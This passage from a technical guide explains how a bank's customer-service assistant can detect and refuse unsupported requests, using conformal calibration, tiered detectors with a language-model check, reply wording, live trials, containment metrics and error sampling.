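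The bank sets aside n supported requests that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and calculates a suspicion score for each. When a new request arrives, it counts how many calibration scores are at least as extreme:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 5 of 199 calibration requests are at least as suspicious as the new one, p is 6/200, or 0.03. With a limit of 0.05, the assistant refuses.

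The guarantee holds because a new supported request from the same source as the calibration requests is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked. The assistant refuses it only if it is among the 10 most suspicious, which happens at most 5% of the time. This is true for any score, however poor, and any distribution of scores. The only requirement is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new request in with the calibration requests would make no statistical difference.

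The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With one set of 199 requests, the long-run false-refusal rate will usually be between 2% and 8%. With 1,999 requests, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

As *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out in a study of phishing detection, this p-value only controls how often the system flags legitimate examples and doesn't improve how the score ranks examples. It is not the probability that the request is supported. Conformal refusal therefore doesn't guarantee any level of recall on unsupported requests. If the bank replaced its detector with a random number generator, the assistant would still refuse about 5% of supported requests, but it would also refuse only about 5% of unsupported ones.

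### What SCOPE refuses

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal refusal using scores computed from a language model's internal representations. The system takes the model's representation of a request at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate supported requests from a sample of unsupported ones. It then sets the threshold using only supported requests, with a target of 5% false refusals. In tests on five datasets, the actual rates were between 1.1% and 8.6%. The guarantee applies to the average rate across samples, so a rate of 8.6% doesn't contradict it.

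The researchers also compared the linear score with distance scores on the same layer, using the same conformal method for every score. The table gives the share of each group that the system refused.

| Supported data | New inputs | Should refuse? | Linear | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | German–English translation data | Yes | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from MNLI | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
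| Travel requests | Banking requests | Yes | 94% | 92% | 67% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | Yes | 4% | 18% | 9% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrased supported requests | No | 13% | 100% | 73% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | No | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The linear score refused 4% of requests for unsupported banking intents, about the same as random scores would. Its AUROC in this test was 45%, but elsewhere the paper reports 95.8% on BANKING77 for the same kind of score. These two AUROCs are hard to reconcile, though the higher one may come from unsupported intents that were in the linear classifier's training data, much like the seen services in Qian and colleagues' tests.

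In the second row, Mahalanobis distance refused none of the sentence pairs even though its AUROC was 84%. Most of the pairs had larger distances than most of the newsgroup posts, but the 5% of posts with the largest distances all exceeded every pair, so every pair stayed below the threshold.

In the fifth row, exchangeability fails. A language model reworded 500 supported banking requests without changing their intent, and Mahalanobis distance refused all of them. The guarantee of about 5% false refusals applied only to requests like those in the calibration set. The bank might see a smaller effect, because real customers' rewording probably varies more in style than text from a single language model. It should still recalibrate with requests from each new channel and measure false refusals there before relying on the old threshold.

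SCOPE also tests whether a stream of requests contains more refusals than the calibration would explain. It starts with an evidence value of 1. With the paper's settings, each refusal multiplies the value by about 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. The system raises an alarm when the value reaches 100, so three refusals in a row would be enough. If the refusal rate is no higher than the calibrated one, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

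On the unsupported banking intents, Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm in 76% of runs even though it refused only 18% of the requests. A weak detector can therefore still show that the traffic has changed. But Mahalanobis distance also raised an alarm in every run with paraphrased requests, so somebody has to read the requests to find out whether customers want a new service or are just phrasing their requests differently.

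### Asking the customer to choose

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of likely intents instead of a refusal. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CICC that keeps every intent whose probability is above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using labeled examples of supported requests, so that the set contains the correct intent in, say, 95% of cases. If only one intent remains, the assistant acts on it. If a few remain, it asks the customer which one they meant. If there are more than a chosen maximum, usually seven, it asks the customer to rephrase or passes them to a human agent.

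Suppose the bank's cutoff is 0.2 and its maximum is two intents. For "I'm not sure I can make rent", the classifier might give balance a probability of 0.55, transfer 0.40 and fraud 0.05, so the assistant would ask whether the customer wants to see a balance or move money. The football question has probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. All three are above the cutoff, which exceeds the maximum of two intents, so the assistant asks the customer to rephrase. For the request to cancel a transfer, only the transfer intent remains, with a probability of 0.98, so the assistant wrongly starts a transfer.

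On BANKING77, with a target of 97%, CICC's set of intents contained the correct one 98% of the time. The set had a single intent for 73% of the requests that CICC didn't reject, and the clarifying questions offered 2.8 choices on average. Real traffic was harder. On a Dutch-language banking dataset from industry, with a target of 90%, only 25% of the sets had a single intent, and CICC rejected 11% of requests as too ambiguous.

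The target also differs from the accuracy of the answers customers receive directly. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes this distinction for conformal predictors that act only when the set contains a single label. On the Dutch data, 9% of the sets missed the correct intent. In the worst case, all of those misses are among the 25% of sets with a single intent, and 36% of the direct answers are wrong. The true figure is probably much lower, because single-intent sets come from the classifier's more confident predictions, but the bank has to measure it.

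A large set can indicate that a request is unsupported, although the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of detection. With the settings for ordinary use, CICC's F1 score for detecting out-of-scope requests on CLINC150 was 0.07, despite an AUROC of 88%. The researchers then tuned the settings on labeled out-of-scope requests, raising the target from 99% to 99.5% and lowering the maximum set size from seven intents to six, which increased F1 to 0.91. On BANKING77, the same procedure raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.90, but that test was easy because its unsupported requests were questions about flights.

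The large effect of such a small change in the settings is a reason for caution. Another drawback of the tuned settings is that, according to the researchers, they would lead to many more clarifying questions, and longer ones, in ordinary conversations.

*Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026) calibrates for intent errors instead, using a classifier's confidence ranking to set a rule for accepting or deferring requests. Intent errors are closer to what the bank cares about when it moves money. Any error limit set this way covers unsupported requests only if the calibration data include them in realistic proportions, so the bank still needs labeled live traffic.

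### A results table for the bank

The bank should fix one threshold, run all four test sets at that threshold, and report each result with its sample size and a confidence interval. The figures below are invented, but they match the 97% and 60% in the earlier example. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual margin of error when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Result | Requests | 95% confidence interval |
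|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, familiar wording: correct intent | 92% | 1,000 | 90.2–93.5% |
| Supported, familiar wording: false refusals | 4% | 1,000 | 3.0–5.4% |
| Supported, unfamiliar wording: correct intent | 76% | 400 | 71.6–79.9% |
| Supported, unfamiliar wording: false refusals | 15% | 400 | 11.8–18.8% |
| Unsupported, about banking: recall | 60% | 400 | 55.1–64.7% |
| Unsupported, other subjects: recall | 97% | 400 | 94.8–98.3% |

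For each kind of supported request, the table lists refusals and wrong labels in separate rows. With familiar wording, the assistant refuses 4% of requests and gives another 4% the wrong intent. With unfamiliar wording, it refuses 15% and mislabels 9%, so a looser threshold would prevent only some of those errors.

A row with no errors should still include a confidence interval. If the assistant refuses all 100 test requests of one kind, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be 3% or 4%, which may be too high for requests that move money.

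## Running the refusal system: order of checks, replies and monitoring

A live assistant needs more than one detector, because a score that catches the football question can miss the request to cancel a transfer. Running every detector on every request would be slow, so the bank can order them from fastest to slowest. A fast filter stops requests unrelated to banking, the intent classifier labels the rest, and a language model checks the doubtful cases before the assistant acts.

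### Three requests, three paths

The filter can be a distance score from a pretrained encoder, which separated unrelated texts almost perfectly in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. Its threshold should be lenient, because later checks never see the requests it refuses. If it wrongly refuses 2% of supported requests, the assistant can handle at most 98% of them. Two cutoffs work better than one, with the filter refusing requests beyond the outer cutoff and marking those between the two as unusual.

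The language model then checks a request if the filter marked it as unusual, if the classifier's confidence is below the threshold for that intent, or if the action would move money. The last rule applies at any confidence because the classifier, with 98% confidence, mistook the request to cancel a transfer for a request to make one. The table shows how the system handles three requests, with invented scores for the slang question.

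| Request | Filter | Classifier | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the football last night | Beyond the outer cutoff | Not run | Not run | Refuses |
| Cancel the transfer I sent to my brother this morning | Ordinary | Transfer, 98% | Doesn't match "make a transfer" | Refuses |
| How much dosh have i got left | Unusual | Balance, 62% | Matches "check a balance" | Gives the balance |

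The slower check can also prevent a false refusal, as it did with the slang question. Given the costs in the last section, the assistant must be at least 67% confident to read out a balance, so without the language model it would have refused this customer's question.

Rodrigues and Vas recommend a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier handles clear requests and a language model takes over when the classifier's confidence is low or speech recognition has made many errors. They didn't test this combination, but they cite Arora and colleagues, who kept most of a language model's accuracy at half the delay by sending it only the uncertain requests. The bank can't count speech recognition errors during a live call because it has no correct transcript to compare against, so it would have to use the speech recognizer's confidence instead.

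The bank also needs a rule for when the language model is slow or unavailable. The assistant could then answer balance questions using only the classifier's prediction, since a mistake there does little harm. For transfers, it should read back the amount and the recipient and wait for the customer to agree. This step is sensible even when the language model is working, because a customer who wanted to stop a payment will notice an offer to send another one.

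### What the checks cost

At the 25 cents per 1,000 requests that Claude Haiku cost in Rodrigues and Vas's study, checking all of a million requests a day would cost

1,000,000 / 1,000 × $0.25 = $250 a day

and checking 15% of them would cost

150,000 / 1,000 × $0.25 = $37.50 a day

The 15% is an assumption: transfers might make up 10% of requests and other doubtful requests 5%. If transfers made up 40% of requests, the daily cost would be at least $100. The price per check could be lower, because Haiku's prompt in that study listed all 150 intent names and a prompt about a single intent can be shorter.

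Checking 15% of requests instead of all of them saves $212.50 a day, which is not much for a bank of that size. If a call to a human agent costs $5, about 43 extra calls a day would cancel the saving, or about one for every 20,000 requests that skip the check. Cost is therefore a weak reason to check selectively, and a bank with fewer requests could ignore it.

Delay is a better reason to check selectively. A check takes about a second, and with selective checking only 150,000 customers a day have to wait. On IBM's platform for virtual assistants, Qian and colleagues allow 10 milliseconds for all processing of a request before the reply, including spell-checking, intent classification and out-of-scope detection. One call to a language model would take about a hundred times as long.

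### Matching the reply to the request

A refusal can offer the customer no further help, or it can tell them where to go next. The most useful reply depends on why the assistant is refusing.

| Case | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | Who won the football last night | "I can check your balance, send money or report fraud." |
| Unsupported, but a supported service would help | Has the money left my account yet | "I can't track transfers, but I can show you your balance." |
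| Unsupported, and no supported service would help | Cancel the transfer I sent to my brother | "I can't cancel transfers, so I haven't stopped this one. I'm connecting you to someone who can help." |
| Ambiguous | I'm not sure I can make rent | "Do you want to see your balance, send money or do something else?" |

Someone at the bank should write a reply for each common unsupported service, and the language model should choose among these replies. This is safer than having the assistant offer the classifier's best guess as the alternative service. For the request to cancel a transfer, the best guess is making a transfer, which is the opposite of what the customer wants.

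The clarifying question includes "something else" for a similar reason. Qian and colleagues point out that clarifying questions help an assistant resolve more conversations by itself, but that the assistant looks foolish if it offers a list of supported services to someone who wants none of them. The choices can come from conformal prediction's sets of likely intents, and the bank can add "something else" to every set.

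Most research on how people react to refusals concerns harmful requests or questions the system can't answer, so it applies to the bank only by analogy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that people consider brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect them. Its own scheme distinguishes between offering an alternative (for the bank, "I can help with other things") and providing one (the phone number for stopping a payment).

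The scheme also sorts refusals by the reason they give, because the reason implies who is at fault. Citing inability puts the fault on the assistant, citing a policy puts it on an outside authority, and citing ethics puts it on the person asking. When the researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models, most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons. A customer who wants to cancel a transfer has done nothing wrong, so the bank's reply should cite inability. Writing that reply in advance prevents the model from falsely saying that it cancelled the transfer. It also removes the risk of moralizing, although the study gives no evidence that the models would moralize about a bank transfer.

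In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of refusal. They had 480 people put requests to four chatbots and rate the replies, which produced 3,840 ratings. The replies ranged from a flat refusal, through a refusal with a reason and an offer of related information, to full compliance. Partial compliance, which gave general information without the details that someone could act on, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

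A bank shouldn't copy that reply as it stands. The researchers define partial compliance as a cooperative-sounding, deliberately vague reply in which the assistant never states that it is refusing. That may suit a request for something dangerous, where the aim is to withhold details politely. But a customer who asks to cancel a transfer and gets a friendly explanation of how cancellations work might think the bank has stopped the payment. The bank can keep the helpful information but should first say plainly that the assistant hasn't done what the customer asked.

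In the same study, how well the reply matched the person's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor it examined. This is a reason to list the assistant's services at the start of the conversation, though the study didn't test this.

How often the assistant refuses also affects how people react to its refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Refusing didn't make people trust the system more either, because they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always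 answered.

None of those refusals offered another service or a person, so the bank's replies might do better. Still, a well-worded explanation probably won't satisfy a customer who has just read a similar one. A reasonable rule is to offer a human agent after the second refusal in a conversation, and to pass on the earlier messages so the customer doesn't have to start again.

### Trying a new detector on live traffic

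A new detector can do well on the bank's own test sets and still behave badly in use. Before letting their new detector affect customers, Qian and colleagues ran it for months on a random 10% of live requests and recorded what it would have done. For more than 85% of requests, the highest confidence changed by less than 10%.

They measured the change because companies on the platform build rules around the confidence score. When the score falls below a certain level, one company might hand the conversation to an agent, and another might ask a follow-up question. If a new detector shifted every score, those rules would trigger on the wrong requests, even if the detector ranked requests better than the old one.

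The result shows that the update was unlikely to disrupt most conversations, but it isn't evidence that the new detector was more accurate, because nobody had labeled the live requests. A small change can also matter near a threshold. If the confidence falls from 0.21 to 0.19, a change of less than 10%, it crosses the platform's default threshold of 0.2 and the assistant refuses a request it used to answer.

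The bank can get more from such a trial by labeling the requests on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose there are 300 of these among 10,000 requests:

| Disagreement | Requests | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new detector refuses | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Only the old detector refuses | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The new detector would prevent 140 wrong acceptances and add 10, a net reduction of 130. It would also prevent 90 false refusals and add 60, a net reduction of 30. Reviewers need to read only 300 requests to learn this, because the detectors make the same mistakes on the other 9,700. Those shared mistakes aren't counted, so the comparison doesn't reveal either detector's total error rate. A silent trial also can't show how customers react to the new refusals, so the bank should next switch the detector on for a small share of customers.

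### When a wrong answer counts as a success

Businesses often judge an assistant by containment, the share of conversations that it doesn't pass to a person. Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 single-request conversations, of which 50 contain an unsupported request. Both answer every supported request and pass every request they refuse to a person.

| | Unsupported requests refused | Wrong acceptances | Containment |
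|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 45 | 5 | 95.5% |
| Assistant B | 10 | 40 | 99.0% |

Assistant B has the better containment rate because it gave 40 customers a wrong answer instead of transferring them to a person. Some of them will then ask for an agent, which lowers the rate, but others will give up, visit a branch or fail to notice the mistake, and they still count as contained. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on customer-service systems, likewise criticizes dashboards that count a closed chat as a success.

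Customer ratings don't reliably correct for this. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were most satisfied with correct answers but preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong ones as less accurate. The questions were general knowledge, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A customer whose bank has sent a payment twice would be less forgiving, but may discover the mistake only after rating the conversation.

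Qian and colleagues count a conversation as contained unless it goes to a person "for quality reasons". Under this definition, the bank can stop counting intended handoffs, such as those for cancelled transfers, as failures. It should also check how many customers whose conversations were contained contact it again about the same matter within a week, and report wrong acceptances beside the containment rate.

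### Sampling the answered requests

Refusals are easy to review because the system can list them all. For each refusal, the system should record which check refused the request, the scores, and the versions of the scope statements and thresholds in use. A reviewer can then mark each one as a false refusal, an unsupported banking request or a request unrelated to banking. If most false refusals come from the filter and involve slang, for example, the outer cutoff is too strict.

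Wrong acceptances are much harder to find. In the last section's example, only 50 of the 9,075 accepted requests were unsupported, so a random sample of 400 would contain about two. It is more efficient to sample heavily where mistakes are likely or expensive, and then weight the results by the size of each group:

| Accepted requests | Total | Read | Unsupported | Estimated total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
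| Transfers | 1,075 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 32 |
| All others | 8,000 | 400 | 1 (0.25%) | 20 |

The estimate is 52 wrong acceptances, or 0.6% of accepted requests. Without the weighting, it would be 1.6% (13 errors in 800). The estimate for the second group depends on a single error, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 112 requests. The bank should combine several weeks of samples before drawing conclusions.

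These figures also give the out-of-scope recall on live traffic. With 450 correct refusals and an estimated 52 wrong acceptances, it is 450 / 502, or about 90%. As with the test sets, the bank should calculate it separately for banking requests and requests on other subjects.

To choose which service to add next, the bank can group a month of correctly refused banking requests by meaning. It might find 700 about cancelling transfers, 400 about mortgages and 250 about disputed charges. These counts understate demand for services that resemble supported ones, because the assistant is more likely to accept those requests by mistake, and those it accepts are missing from the list of refusals. Before ranking the groups, the bank should add its estimates of these mistakes from the sample of answered requests. For a group of false refusals, the service already exists, so the bank only needs to give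 the classifier examples of how people ask for it.

### When the scope changes

If the bank lets its assistant cancel transfers, every cancellation request it collected as a negative example becomes a supported request with the wrong label. The reverse happened in one of Qian and colleagues' test collections, where requests to set, cancel and show reminders became unsupported even though their wording stayed the same.

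If an outdated negative such as "stop the payment I made to my sister" stays in the discounting method's index, the assistant will keep refusing the customers the new service is for. The scope statement for transfers in the language model's prompt should still exclude cancellations, but it now has to point to the new intent. The new intent also needs its own exclusions, such as changing the amount of a transfer.

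Old test labels can make a successful update look like a failure. Suppose the bank updates its assistant to cancel transfers, and 100 of the 400 unsupported banking requests in its test data ask for this. The updated assistant handles all 100 correctly and refuses 180 of the other 300, so its recall on unsupported requests is 60%. With the old labels, recall appears to be 180 out of 400, or 45%. The bank should move the 100 requests to the supported test set and collect new unsupported ones that are close to the new service, such as requests to cancel a card payment.

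The bank can edit a prompt in minutes, but the trained classifier has no label for cancellations until the bank retrains it. Until then, the classifier will probably label cancellations as transfers, the language model will correctly reject that guess, and the assistant will refuse a service it now offers. To avoid this, the bank can have the language model choose from the full list of services whenever it rejects the classifier's guess. Retraining can be quick, and on IBM's platform 99% of out-of-scope detectors train within 30 seconds. Relabeling the examples takes longer, but it goes faster if the bank stores each label with the version of the scope statement that the labeler used.

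The thresholds need resetting too. If 5% of requests were unsupported and cancellations accounted for one percentage point of that, about 4% remain unsupported, and the old threshold may now be too strict. The new intent also needs a threshold based on the consequences of its own errors, since cancelling a payment by mistake could leave someone's rent unpaid.

Withdrawing a service requires the same changes in reverse. Customers will keep asking for it for months, so these requests should get their own reply, saying that the assistant no longer offers the service and telling customers where to go instead.
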